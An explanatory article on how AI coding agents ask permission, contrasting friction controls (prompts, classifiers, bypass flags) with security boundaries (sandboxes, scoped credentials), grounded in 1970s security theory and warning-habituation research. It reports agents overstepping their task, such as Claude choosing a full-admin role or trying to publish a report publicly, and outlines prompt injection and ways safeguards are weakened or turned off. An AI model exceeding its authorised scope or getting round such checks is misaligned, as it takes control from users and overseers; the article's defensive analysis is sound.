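# Friction Controls and Security Boundaries in AI Agent Permission Systems

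## How AI agents request permission to act

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. It works on a task by reading and changing files, running programs and calling outside services until it finishes or someone stops it. The most common kind on personal computers is the coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, or the agent in the code editor Cursor. A session can involve hundreds of actions, and a single bad one can wipe a folder or leak a password. These products therefore include a permission system, which determines which actions run immediately and which must wait for approval.

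Permission systems combine friction controls and security boundaries. A friction control, such as a confirmation dialog, slows an action, warns the user or asks for approval, and the user (or a program acting as the user) can approve the action or turn the control off. A security boundary, such as an operating-system rule that keeps a program out of a folder, is enforced outside the agent's reach and blocks a forbidden action whatever the agent or a hurried user does. Users often see both kinds together, as in Cursor, which puts its approval settings and its limits on file access on the same settings page.

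### Model, harness and user account

A language model on its own only produces text. It acts through a surrounding program, the harness, in a loop described in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026). The model receives a list of available tools and emits a tool call, a structured request to do one thing, such as reading a file. The harness carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which then issues its next call.

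Some tools are built into the harness and do one fixed job, such as searching a folder or editing a file. Because the harness's own code does the work, it can check the file's path before touching it. The shell tool instead passes any command the model writes to a shell, the program through which people type commands to an operating system. That command can start any program on the machine, but the harness can check only the command's text. Rules on the built-in tools also do not apply to the shell, so an agent barred from opening a file with the built-in reader can often print the same file with the shell command `cat`.

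Operating systems attach privileges to user accounts, so a harness that a developer starts from a terminal, and every program it launches, runs with the developer's privileges. Unless something restricts that access, the agent can open whatever the developer can open, including other projects, keys for logging in to company servers, and tokens that cloud tools have saved to disk. The agent gets this access when the harness starts, without anyone having to decide to grant it.

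Some agents run in a vendor's data centre instead of on the user's computer. Cursor's cloud agents each have a dedicated machine and never ask for approval. Codex's cloud version makes stored secrets available while it sets up the environment and removes them before the agent starts work, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

### The path of one request

Suppose a developer opens Claude Code in a project folder and types "fix the failing test". The model will probably start by calling a shell command, `npm test`, to see the failure. Before running it, the harness checks the command against its stored rules. Anthropic's documentation for the current default mode lists these checks in order, and the first matching step decides the outcome, with a few exceptions. A deny rule blocks the call, an ask rule opens a dialog, and an allow rule for `npm test` lets it run.

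The model now reads the test and changes a line of source code. No rule mentions these files, but the model can read and edit anything in the project folder without review, except protected locations such as the `.git` folder, which holds the project's history.

The fix then requires a package that is missing from the machine. `npm install` matches no rule and does more than read, so the harness sends it to a permission classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each action in place of the user. By default, the classifier lets the agent install packages that the project's files already declare. It blocks downloading a script and running it directly, among other things. After a block, the agent receives the reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user for permission.

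Had the developer chosen Manual mode, the edit and the installation would each normally have stopped the agent until the user answered.

Approval determines whether a command runs, while a sandbox, if there is one, uses operating system restrictions to limit the files and network addresses the command can reach. Products apply the sandbox at different points in the sequence, which affects how they handle `npm install`. Claude Code sends this command to the classifier. Codex runs it in a sandbox with the network switched off, so if the installation needs the network, Codex asks the user. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes a third order: stored rules, then the sandbox, then a classifier for commands the sandbox cannot accommodate. Cursor's sandbox allows access to the main package registries by default, so `npm install` can run there without a prompt.

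### The controls in use

The lightest control is a written instruction. Developers put standing instructions in a project file, `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code or `.cursorrules` for Cursor. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) point out in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that these files only work if the model complies. Instructions given in conversation can also be lost when the harness condenses a long session to save space. Claude Code's classifier treats "don't push" as a reason to block a push, but it rereads the conversation at every check, so it may no longer find the instruction there. Anthropic advises using a deny rule for anything that needs a hard guarantee.

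A warning tells the user about a danger and lets them decide whether to proceed. The first time someone starts Claude Code with its checks off, it shows a dialog for accepting responsibility for what happens next. If the user accepts, Claude Code records this in a settings file and skips the dialog in later sessions.

A permission prompt pauses the agent until the user allows or denies one action. Zhong and colleagues reproduce one from Codex. The user had asked Codex to replace one word in a file, and the prompt displayed a dense shell script that checked for the file, edited it with `sed -i` and searched the result. One of the options was "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i".

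That answer creates an allow rule, a stored rule that lets matching actions run without a prompt. The rule can cover much more than the action on screen. For example, a user who wanted one word changed can end up allowing later uses of a command that rewrites files in place. Users can also write rules by hand. JetBrains' *Add commands to Action Allowlist*, the manual page for the coding agent Junie, describes a rule for the prefix `git` that permits the harmless `git status` but also `git push`, which sends code to a server. Junie checks each part of a chained command separately, so a forbidden command cannot run just because it is chained to a permitted one. A deny rule blocks any action that matches it. Zed's *Tool Permissions* describes an editor in which deny rules override rules that ask, which override rules that allow. A few fixed blocks on commands such as deleting the home directory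 override all three.

A bypass flag turns off permission prompts for a session. Claude Code's is `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, and Codex's is `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, or `--yolo` for short. Junie has "brave mode" and Cursor has "Run Everything". The Codex flag also removes the sandbox, while Claude Code's flag leaves deny rules in force. Claude Code also still asks before running a command that it recognises as deleting the home directory, or refuses to run it if no one is available to answer. Users can disable this check by setting the variable `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`. Anthropic recommends bypass mode only in isolated environments such as containers.

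Permission classifiers are meant to provide a middle ground between prompting the user constantly and never prompting. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) introduced OpenAI's version, in which a separate agent, instead of the user, reviews Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox. Cursor's equivalent, also named Auto-review, runs on a small model, currently Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. In its forum notice *Auto-review Run Mode*, Cursor tells users to treat the feature as a convenience and "not a security boundary", because it can allow actions it should block and block actions it should allow.

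Sandboxes can also reduce the number of prompts. Wiesen recalls in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex had no sandbox on Windows in September 2025, so users had to approve nearly every command, including reads, or give the agent full access. With a sandbox, the harness can let ordinary work proceed and prompt the user only about exceptions. The operating system enforces the sandbox's limits, but the user normally sets them; Bolin (2026) describes user-controlled file and network limits in *Inside the Codex sandbox*.

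A scoped credential is a key or token that a service accepts only for named operations or resources, such as a cloud login that can only view bills. The provider's servers enforce the limit, so neither the agent nor its harness can bypass it. However, an agent can still request too broad a scope. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident in which an employee asked Claude to set up read-only billing access, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. The classifier caught the mismatch, but the provider would have accepted either role.

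*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) arranges the controls in four layers: instructions, permission rules, sandboxing and operating-system isolation. Soldani calls the instructions advisory and the other layers enforced. This distinction holds for the agent but not fully for the user, who can edit personal rules or start the next session without a sandbox. Soldani notes that users cannot unset a policy managed by the organisation, but this is the only exception.

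### Product defaults at the end of 2026

Most users see the controls that a product turns on by default, and vendors changed these defaults quickly during 2026. Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April. They found limits on scope in 16, user approval at run time in 15, and written policies or rules in 14. They found no system in which a model judged each action against the user's request, and took this as evidence that people have to stay in the loop. That argument is now weaker because Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, all among the products they discuss, now offer such a model, and two of the three use it by default.

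Cursor retired its "Ask Every Time" mode for new users on 22 May 2026 and made Auto-review the recommended default a week later. Anthropic announced its change on 7 August, and from 14 August new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode, in which the classifier replaces routine prompts. Enterprise customers and those using the model through cloud providers initially had to opt in. On 22 October the company said that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week, again for Pro, Max and Team. By November its documentation listed auto mode as the default for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan and provider.

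Users who had already chosen another default keep it, while organisations under Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law start in Manual mode. Scripted runs also start in Manual mode, but no one is present to answer permission requests, so the harness denies any call that needs approval.

OpenAI still lists the user as the default reviewer of approval requests. *权限*, the newer Chinese edition of its permissions page, recommends "Ask for approval" as the starting point for most tasks. In the desktop app, users must enable Auto-review and full access in settings before either appears in the menu. Junie and Zed also ask the user by default.

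The table is based on Zhong and colleagues' comparison of six harnesses, with entries updated where vendors have since changed their products. For example, the original comparison still listed Claude Code as asking for permission before editing project files.

| Agent | Edits to project files | Shell commands with no matching user rule | Sandbox | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Run without asking | Read-only commands run; classifier reviews the rest | Opt-in | Anthropic; sandbox from Zhong and colleagues |
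| Codex | Run without asking | Run in the sandbox; user approves anything beyond it | On, without network | OpenAI |
| Cursor | Run without asking | Run in the sandbox if possible; otherwise classifier | On, with listed network addresses | Cursor; edits from Zhong and colleagues |
| OpenCode | Run without asking | About 10 built-in rules | None | Zhong and colleagues |
| Gemini CLI | Ask | About 75 built-in rules | Opt-in | Zhong and colleagues |
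| VS Code Copilot | Ask | About 120 built-in rules | Opt-in | Zhong and colleagues |

The Codex row applies to folders under version control, where a developer can recover earlier versions of a file. For other folders, Codex recommends read-only access. Even when the sandbox is listed as "On", both Codex and Cursor can rerun a command outside it after the command fails inside. In Codex the user approves the rerun by default, and in Cursor the classifier reviews it.

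### Mistakes, overreach and attacks

Harm from an agent can start in three places, and a control that works against one may do nothing about another.

The agent may make a mistake while attempting what the user asked. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent tried to delete a file named "~". The shell interprets an unquoted tilde as the user's home directory, so the command deleted that directory instead.

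The agent may exceed its task by issuing commands that work as intended but go beyond what the user asked for or authorised. Such actions are out of scope even if something stops them. Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The command was sound and served the goal of delivering the report, but nobody had authorised publication, and the classifier blocked it. Zhong and colleagues count wrong scope as one variety of wrong action, but the distinction is worth keeping because better command-writing would have saved the home directory but would not have prevented the attempt to publish the report.

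An attacker may also redirect the agent, usually through prompt injection. This means hiding instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page, a project file or a bug report on GitHub. The model receives the user's request and the attacker's text through the same channel and may follow either, so written instructions to the agent are weak protection against this attack.

An attacker can also tamper with the software an agent runs rather than with the model. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, an agent builds a project with the ordinary command `cargo build`, and a malicious dependency's build script reads the user's login key and alters the shell's configuration. The agent has made no error and stayed within its task, and a permission prompt would have shown the user only `cargo build`.

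## What makes a control a security boundary

An operating-system rule that stops `cargo build` from reading the login key would prevent the theft whether or not anyone suspected the dependency. In the early 1970s, when the untrusted party was another programmer on a shared mainframe, researchers worked out the requirements for such a rule.

### The reference monitor

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use one computer at the same time. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported a panel's plan for making that safe. The threat was a malicious user with a legitimate account, who could write a program to reach other people's data. The panel thought commercial systems could not withstand such a user, because their designers had assumed a benign environment and built controls to contain accidents and errors.

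The plan centred on the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. Anderson set three requirements:

- It must be tamper-proof, since a program that can alter the mechanism can make its checks worthless.
- It must always be invoked. Any program that may skip the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same requirements.
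- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

Anderson then showed how a Honeywell operating system, GCOS III, failed to meet these requirements. The hardware confined each program to its own area of memory, but the operating system suspended that check while doing jobs such as input and output for the program. The operating system could not itself qualify as the reference monitor because, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, it was far too large to test completely. Testers had already broken into it several times. Anderson also warned that a failed break-in leaves a system's security unknown.

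Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), three of which bear directly on agents. One of them, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object. They advise scepticism about saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the user's authority may have changed since. An allow rule created by clicking "don't ask again" is a remembered result of this kind.

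Least privilege means running each program with only the privileges its job requires, which limits the damage from an accident. An agent that inherits a developer's whole account starts with every privilege the developer has, whether or not its job requires it.

A system with fail-safe defaults refuses access unless a rule grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder favor this because users soon notice when an entry missing from a list of permitted actions blocks legitimate work, whereas an entry missing from a list of forbidden actions allows something harmful, perhaps without anyone noticing.

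Saltzer and Schroeder's definition of protection also excludes features that only prevent mistakes. Many systems of the time had such features, which could make accidental breaches rare, but the paper rejects any claim that they provided security. Its glossary defines a term close to "friction control": a "prescript" is a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which creates an opportunity to judge whether the access is needed and so discourages abuse.

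*A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) found that least privilege had become standard in security practice, while complete mediation and simplicity had not caught on. The command filters in coding agents fit that pattern. Zhong and colleagues counted about 4,700 lines of code behind Codex's default command rules and 5,600 behind those in VS Code Copilot. This code still has to infer a command's effects from its text.

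### Three questions for an agent control

These requirements translate into three questions about any control on an agent:

1. Does it cover every route to the effect?
2. Can the agent, or a program running as the user, switch it off?
3. Does its verdict depend on someone's attention?

A security boundary must cover every action, must be impossible to switch off, and must not depend on a person's attention. The first two requirements restate Anderson's "always invoked" and "tamper-proof". The third adapts his requirement for complete testing. Engineers can test a small piece of code against its specification, but they cannot test in advance how a person will answer the two-hundredth prompt of the day.

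Whether a control is a security boundary depends on which effect it should prevent and who might cause it. For example, Microsoft treats the separation between Windows user accounts as a boundary. That separation does not keep a coding agent away from the developer's own files, because the agent runs in the developer's account.

A control can also do well on two questions and badly on the third. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, an experimental filesystem that checks file access at a layer below every program the agent starts, so the check applies whichever command attempts the access. When a program tries to read a sensitive file that no rule covers, YoloFS blocks the read and asks the user. Its coverage matches that of a reference monitor, but the decision still depends on the user's attention. Once the user has stored a rule denying access to that file, YoloFS blocks later attempts without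 asking.

### Hard cases

A deny rule can stop an agent's file-reading tool from opening a login key, and the harness enforces the rule whatever the user is doing. According to *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, such a rule stops the tool but not the processes that the shell starts, so it is a boundary around the tool and leaves the file exposed to those processes. The tool's own check can also fail if it compares only the text of a path, because a link inside a permitted folder may point to a file outside it. The harness has to find the file's real location before deciding whether to allow access.

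Command allowlists have a similar weakness because they match a command's text, while the harm comes from what the command does. In *Serious permissions model for auto-run commands*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user wanted the agent to run tests without asking, but worried that allowing the harmless command for changing folders would also allow an infrastructure deployment that the agent habitually chained after it. Junie addresses that gap by checking each part of a chain separately, but others remain. Some ordinary programs will write files or start other programs when given certain arguments. A rule that allows a project's test command also allows whatever code the test files contain when it runs, and the agent may have just edited those files.

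Deny rules on command text have the opposite problem, because many different commands can have the same effect. The instructor behind the Austin slides allows every shell command on a personal laptop and keeps about 20 deny rules against classic disasters. The slides describe these rules as guardrails against accidents and tell students not to copy the setup. The instructor's protection comes from habitually committing and pushing all important work and reviewing the changes. Anthropic likewise warns that Claude Code's check for commands that delete critical folders can miss some of those commands and does not replace an operating-system control.

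Permission prompts fail the test of whether a control can be switched off, because a bypass flag exists to disable them. It still matters who can set that flag. Claude Code ignores a request for bypass mode in a project's own settings files, so a downloaded project cannot turn the prompts off for whoever opens it. A session that started without the mode enabled cannot enter it later. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code also will not start in this mode with full system privileges, except inside a recognised sandbox. These are sensible obstacles to an accidental or hostile change, but the user can still turn the prompts off with one option at launch.

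An administrator can take that choice away, because Anthropic lets organisations disable both bypass mode and auto mode through managed settings, and a developer cannot restore them from within Claude Code. However, the setting governs only that product, so the developer may still be free to install another agent. The setting also gives weaker protection on a laptop whose user is its administrator. Microsoft points out that Windows administrators can disable security features and uninstall security updates, and a program that gains the user's administrator rights could likewise undo the managed setting.

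A sandbox comes closest to Anderson's design while a command is running inside it. Codex and Cursor use Landlock, a Linux mechanism that lets a running process add restrictions to itself but never remove them, as Zhong and colleagues explain. This protection can be lost when a command fails and the harness offers to run it again outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, an allow rule or bypass mode can approve the second attempt without a prompt. A hostile build script that fails inside the sandbox produces the same request as a harmless one. Claude Code's strict sandbox mode turns off these retries, so the sandbox remains a boundary for the commands it contains.

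Some confirmations happen on the server that receives the request. A code-hosting service can refuse to merge a change into a project's main branch until someone approves it, and this covers every route because every merge passes through the server. Saltzer and Schroeder called the idea separation of privilege and compared it to a safe-deposit box that needs two keys. It works only if the agent does not hold both. Claude Code's classifier has rules against merging a change that no human has approved and against Claude approving its own change. These rules would be unnecessary if the agent's credentials never permitted either action. When the server requires approval from a second person whose login the agent cannot use, the requirement is a boundary against the agent acting alone, though that person may still approve a bad change without reading it.

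Permission classifiers are the hardest case. They need no human attention to reach a verdict, and Claude Code's classifier has some of the protections recommended in the 1970s. The harness removes the contents of files and web pages from its own requests to the classifier, so hostile text there cannot reach the classifier directly. If Anthropic's server returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code refuses it, which is a fail-safe default. However, the classifier does not check every action. Actions that match an allow rule mostly skip it, as do ordinary edits in the project folder. The user can also leave auto mode with a keystroke.

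The deeper problem is that a classifier cannot meet Anderson's requirement of complete testing. It is a large model interpreting language, and nobody can establish beforehand that it will refuse every forbidden action. Anthropic says that auto mode does not guarantee safety, and Cursor says that its equivalent is not a security boundary. A classifier removes the dependence on a tired user but makes errors of its own, so judging its value requires measuring how often it errs.

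### How vendors draw the line

The most explicit vendor policy, Microsoft's security servicing criteria for Windows, comes from outside AI. The criteria, last revised in May 2026, define a security boundary as a logical separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust. Microsoft lists the boundaries it recognises, including those between user accounts, between virtual machines, and between ordinary programs and the core of the operating system. It intends to fix any sufficiently severe vulnerability that lets someone cross one of these boundaries. By default, a component that Microsoft has not listed is not a security boundary.

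Microsoft does not consider Windows Server Containers, which share the host's kernel, a robust boundary between hostile parties. It recommends Hyper-V containers, which use virtual machines, for that purpose. People who run agents in containers on Windows may therefore have weaker isolation than they expect, depending on which type they use.

Microsoft classifies User Account Control (UAC), the Windows dialog that asks before a program gains administrator rights, as "defense in depth". This category covers features that add some security but have limitations by design, and Microsoft doesn't commit to fixing ways around them. Google Project Zero, a team that searches for security flaws, explained UAC's limitations in January 2026. The limited and privileged versions of a user were the same account with shared files and settings, so a limited program could interfere with a privileged one. Windows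 7 then let selected Microsoft programs gain administrator rights without asking, to reduce the number of prompts. Attackers could repurpose some of those programs, and one public collection now lists 81 techniques for getting past UAC.

Microsoft's position on these techniques dates from the Windows Vista era. Neowin quoted Mark Russinovich, then a technical fellow at the company, explaining that UAC was a compromise between security and convenience. He wrote that because UAC did not define a boundary, possible attacks through it were "not security bugs", however easy or far-reaching.

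Microsoft later tried to build a real boundary for the same purpose. Administrator protection creates the privileged process under a hidden, separate account and ends the silent approvals for Microsoft's own programs. In its documentation, Microsoft calls the feature a new security boundary and promises to fix reported bugs. It withdrew the feature in December 2025 over a compatibility problem and planned to release it again. The servicing criteria still do not list Administrator protection, but Microsoft has since treated one bypass as a vulnerability in an advisory, *CVE-2026-42829 Windows Administrator Protection Secure Feature Bypass Vulnerability*.

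The new design still shows the user a dialog, and if the user clicks "allow", the vendor may treat a reported flaw as less serious or not as a flaw at all. Google Project Zero looked for ways to gain administrator rights silently. An attack that displays the prompt and gets the user's approval does not cross the boundary, even though the user may not be able to tell from the program named in the prompt what is about to happen. Similarly, an older Microsoft guide to rating flaws allows a critical flaw in a server product to be rated one grade lower if exploiting it requires the user to do something.

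Separate accounts prevent a program from going around the dialog. They do nothing to ensure that the user understands it.

Agent vendors have nothing as systematic, but their settings and warnings show a similar division. Codex has one setting for what commands can reach and another for when the agent must ask, labeled "boundary" and "approval" in the UT Austin slides. A user can therefore turn off all approval requests without changing the sandbox, or open the sandbox and still be asked. In Claude Code, permission rules control both access and when the agent must ask, tool by tool. When one session launches another, Claude Code normally ignores the variable that disables its last deletion prompt, but Anthropic tells readers in the documentation not to rely on that limit as a security boundary.

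### Opt-in flags and responsibility

When users must turn on a flag to disable permission checks, responsibility for the result shifts toward them. An unwanted deletion looks like a product failure while the checks are active, but the vendor can treat it as a risk the user accepted if the user turned them off with a flag whose name includes "dangerously". Claude Code's first-run dialog explicitly asks the user to accept this responsibility, and the program exits if they decline.

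The person who accepts may not be the person who later runs the agent. An organisation can record the acceptance in its managed settings, and non-interactive runs show no dialog. Someone who copies a launch command from a colleague or a tutorial might never think about the word "dangerously". The transfer of responsibility also doesn't make the agent less likely to make a mistake, and fewer checks remain to stop one.

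The alarming name still has some use. It works as a friction control on the person typing it, and it makes the choice easy for reviewers and other controls to find in scripts. By default, Claude Code's classifier blocks attempts to start another agent without approval or a sandbox, and Anthropic gives `--dangerously-skip-permissions` as an example of what to look for.

Whether a user chooses freely depends on the alternatives. Zhong and colleagues found that people turned on bypass modes to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. If a product offers only constant interruption or no checks, a user's consent to no checks is weak evidence of how much risk they wanted.

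### What researchers have proposed

Michael and Roesner (2026) looked for better alternatives in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, which reviews 21 systems, published between 2024 and 2026, that let users set their own permissions for agents. Their taxonomy separates how a user specifies a policy, how the system derives its internal rules from that input, and what enforces those rules at run time. The table lists the enforcement methods alongside comparable controls from current products. Some of the reviewed systems use more than one method.

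| What enforces the policy | Proposals | Comparable control |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's own compliance | 1 | Written instructions |
| A mechanism defined by a third party, such as a tool provider | 1 | Branch protection on a code server |
| An AI model judging compliance | 3 | Permission classifier |
| Code that an AI model writes for each request | 3 | |
| Code that an AI model writes once, from the policy | 1 | |
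| Automated checks without AI | 12 | Sandbox, deny rule |
| The user, at run time | 3 | Permission prompt |

Michael and Roesner identified three aims across this work, though no system fully achieves all three. Twelve systems try to keep the user's effort low, for instance by accepting policies in plain language or predicting them from the request. Eleven express policies formally, precisely enough for a program to analyze, such as with labels that stop private data from flowing to public destinations. Twelve enforce policies deterministically, so the same action under the same policy always gets the same verdict.

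The conflict is clearest when a user's wishes are turned into rules. Plain language is easy for the user, but an AI model usually has to translate it and may do so incorrectly. Formal rules avoid that translation, but someone has to learn to write them. AC4A and PRUDENTIA came closest to combining the aims. AC4A accepts plain language but does not spell out its formal basis, and it leaves enforcement to functions that outside tool providers write. PRUDENTIA has formal labels and deterministic checks but relies heavily on asking the user.

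Michael and Roesner count asking the user as deterministic enforcement. That makes sense for the two systems that store the user's answer and apply it mechanically to later requests. But the answer still depends on the user's attention, so a system can be deterministic in their sense without being a security boundary. They also found that none of the 21 systems proves its enforcement code correct, so even research prototypes don't meet Anderson's requirement that people be able to check the mechanism completely. Michael and Roesner argue that such proofs would be worth the effort, because the enforcement code is a small part of an agent and the rest could then stay untrusted.

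They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that the prompts did not always appear. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked before every action that its permissions covered, but its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, opened Gmail without asking. In the Claude chatbot, they set creating email drafts to "Needs approval", and Claude sometimes created a draft without asking. In the browser log, the request was marked as needing no approval. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. Even an attentive user could not have refused these actions, because no prompt appeared.

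### Whether the difference is only one of degree

Security boundaries can also fail. Google Project Zero found nine ways to silently bypass Administrator protection, some of them old UAC problems with public test cases. Microsoft fixed all the reported issues, but Neowin later reported that the researcher had reopened one because the patch was incomplete. Someone could fairly conclude that a boundary is just a control that fails less often, and that the sharp distinction is merely a convenient way for vendors to decide which bugs to fix.

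Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, and they offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. A design that breaks one of them needs careful review but may be acceptable. Controls also vary in how much they cover. For example, a sandbox with open network access may protect files from deletion while letting a program send their contents anywhere.

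Security boundaries and friction controls fail for different reasons. Getting through a boundary requires a defect in its code, design or configuration. Once someone finds the defect, the vendor can fix it for every user who installs the update. When a user approves a harmful command, the approval prompt has worked as designed, so there is no comparable defect to patch. The vendor can improve the prompt's wording or show it less often, but the decision will still depend on the user.

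Friction controls and security boundaries also fail differently. Permission prompts become less reliable as they multiply and users tire, while a file restriction is no weaker after a thousand requests. But if a boundary has a defect, one working attack may succeed on every machine that lacks the fix, so a boundary does not necessarily lead to fewer losses overall. Engineers evaluate a boundary by looking for missed routes and faulty code, but to evaluate a friction control they need evidence about how people behave when it interrupts them.

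## Warnings and disabled safeguards before AI agents

Before coding agents existed, psychologists, browser makers and hospitals had collected much of the evidence on how people respond to warnings. They measured whether people notice a warning, how long they look at it and whether they change what they do. The results vary too much between warnings for a single figure to summarize them.

### Habituation

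Habituation is a decline in attention to a signal that recurs without consequence. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains it with a theory from 1970. A person forms a mental model of something when they first see it. When something similar appears, the brain automatically compares it with the model and responds less if the two match. Because the person doesn't decide to pay less attention, advice to be careful may not help much. Attention partly recovers after a break from the signal, because the memory fades.

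Schneier's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* quotes the abstract of an earlier brain-imaging study, which reported a dramatic drop in visual processing after only the second exposure to a warning. Experiments of that kind lasted a single session, so they could not show whether visual processing recovers after a night's rest.

Vance and colleagues therefore scanned the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each day the participants saw 260 images for three seconds each, including ordinary software screens and 40 security warnings shown four times apiece. Twenty of the software screens were new each day so that the researchers could separate habituation to repeated images from general tiredness. The average number of eye fixations, or points where the gaze rests, fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the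 fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline, and the brain scans showed no significant recovery on the last day.

Those participants rated how severe each warning seemed while lying in a scanner, with nothing at stake. In a second experiment in the same paper, people installed apps on their own mobile devices for three weeks and saw about five permission warnings a day. They heeded the warnings substantially less often over time, but the decline was smaller for warnings that kept changing their appearance.

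Habituation also affects what people notice in a familiar dialog. In a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, reviewed by Vance and colleagues, people saw the same message many times in quick succession before its contents changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a 2009 study by Sunshine and colleagues, people remembered how they had answered an earlier warning and gave the same answer to a new one, even when the risk was different. An agent's permission prompts encourage this error because each one shows a new command in the same dialog format.

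### Rare targets

People also tend to miss things that seldom appear, even when their only task is to look for them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the searches contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

People can miss a much larger share of targets when the targets are very rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

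*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out how observers change when targets are rare. It used signal detection theory to measure sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell a target from everything else, and the criterion, which is how much evidence they need before reporting one. Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity, but it shifted the criterion toward answering "absent" by 1.8 on a scale where psychologists conventionally call 0.8 a large effect. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the most extreme results, a pattern that can indicate publication bias.

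Professional searchers, such as radiologists and airport security officers, were no more resistant to the shift than novices in that analysis. The shift was larger when observers learned after every search whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Someone approving an agent's commands gets similar reassurance each time the work continues, even if the command quietly copied a password.

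Researchers still disagree about why the misses happen. After testing 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues mainly blamed mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026). Haste may also contribute, since observers can catch their own mistakes when allowed to correct their last answer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes the effect as hard to mitigate.

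These experiments mostly used pictures, and reading a shell command is a different task. But in both, nearly every case is harmless, so "nothing wrong here" is nearly always the correct answer.

### When ignoring a warning is reasonable

Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that users who reject security advice are often making a sensible economic choice. The advice protects them from a possible loss but takes effort every time they follow it. If *p* is the chance that a warning is genuine, *L* the loss it would prevent and *c* the effort of following it, the warning is worth heeding only when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*.

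Suppose, purely for illustration, that one warning in 10,000 is genuine and that ignoring it would cost the user $500. Heeding a warning is then worth five cents on average. For someone whose time is worth $20 an hour, five cents equals nine seconds, which is hardly enough to read the warning and abandon the task. Herley's own examples included browser warnings about certificates, the digital documents that prove a website's identity. He argued that practically all the certificate warnings ordinary users see are false alarms.

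*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) offers some support for this, citing an earlier finding that a fifth of the thousand most popular sites with encrypted connections triggered a false warning because they were misconfigured. But the argument depends on the size of the loss and who bears it. A bank may refund a stolen $500, but a user whose home directory is deleted bears the loss. The chance *p* can also jump without the user knowing, for example when an attacker has planted instructions in a file the agent is about to read. A habit of dismissing warnings that made sense for months is then no longer worth the risk.

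Removing harmless prompts should help with all of these problems, because people see fewer repetitions, a larger share of the remaining prompts deserves attention, and reading them is more worthwhile. The benefit shrinks if the filter also removes most of the dangerous prompts, because dangerous prompts may then be as rare among the remaining ones as they were before.

### Browser warnings in the field

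Most early studies of browser warnings were done in laboratories and had discouraging results. Akhawe and Felt instead used statistics that Firefox and Chrome collect from users who agree to share them. They recorded 25,405,944 warnings in the spring and early summer of 2013 and counted how often users clicked through (dismissed the warning and continued to the page).

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
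|---|---|---|
| Malware: the site may infect the computer | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing: the site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate: the browser cannot confirm the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Five of these six warnings were heeded by a majority of users, so it is false that everyone ignores warnings. Firefox users obeyed malware warnings, which were almost always correct, more than nine times in ten.

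Akhawe and Felt considered several causes for the gap between the two certificate warnings, which warn of the same danger. One was that Chrome did not let users bypass the warning on certain important sites, such as PayPal and Google, and the study counted only warnings that users could bypass. If people are more careful on such sites, Chrome's figure leaves out some of their most careful decisions. The researchers estimated that this could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points.

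Firefox by default stored an exception once a user had accepted a site's certificate, whereas Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who leaves one site after a warning but visits another nine times despite its warning. The click-through rate would be 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome for the same behaviour. An approval rate for agent prompts has the same weakness, because a product that stores answers leaves repeat approvals out of the count.

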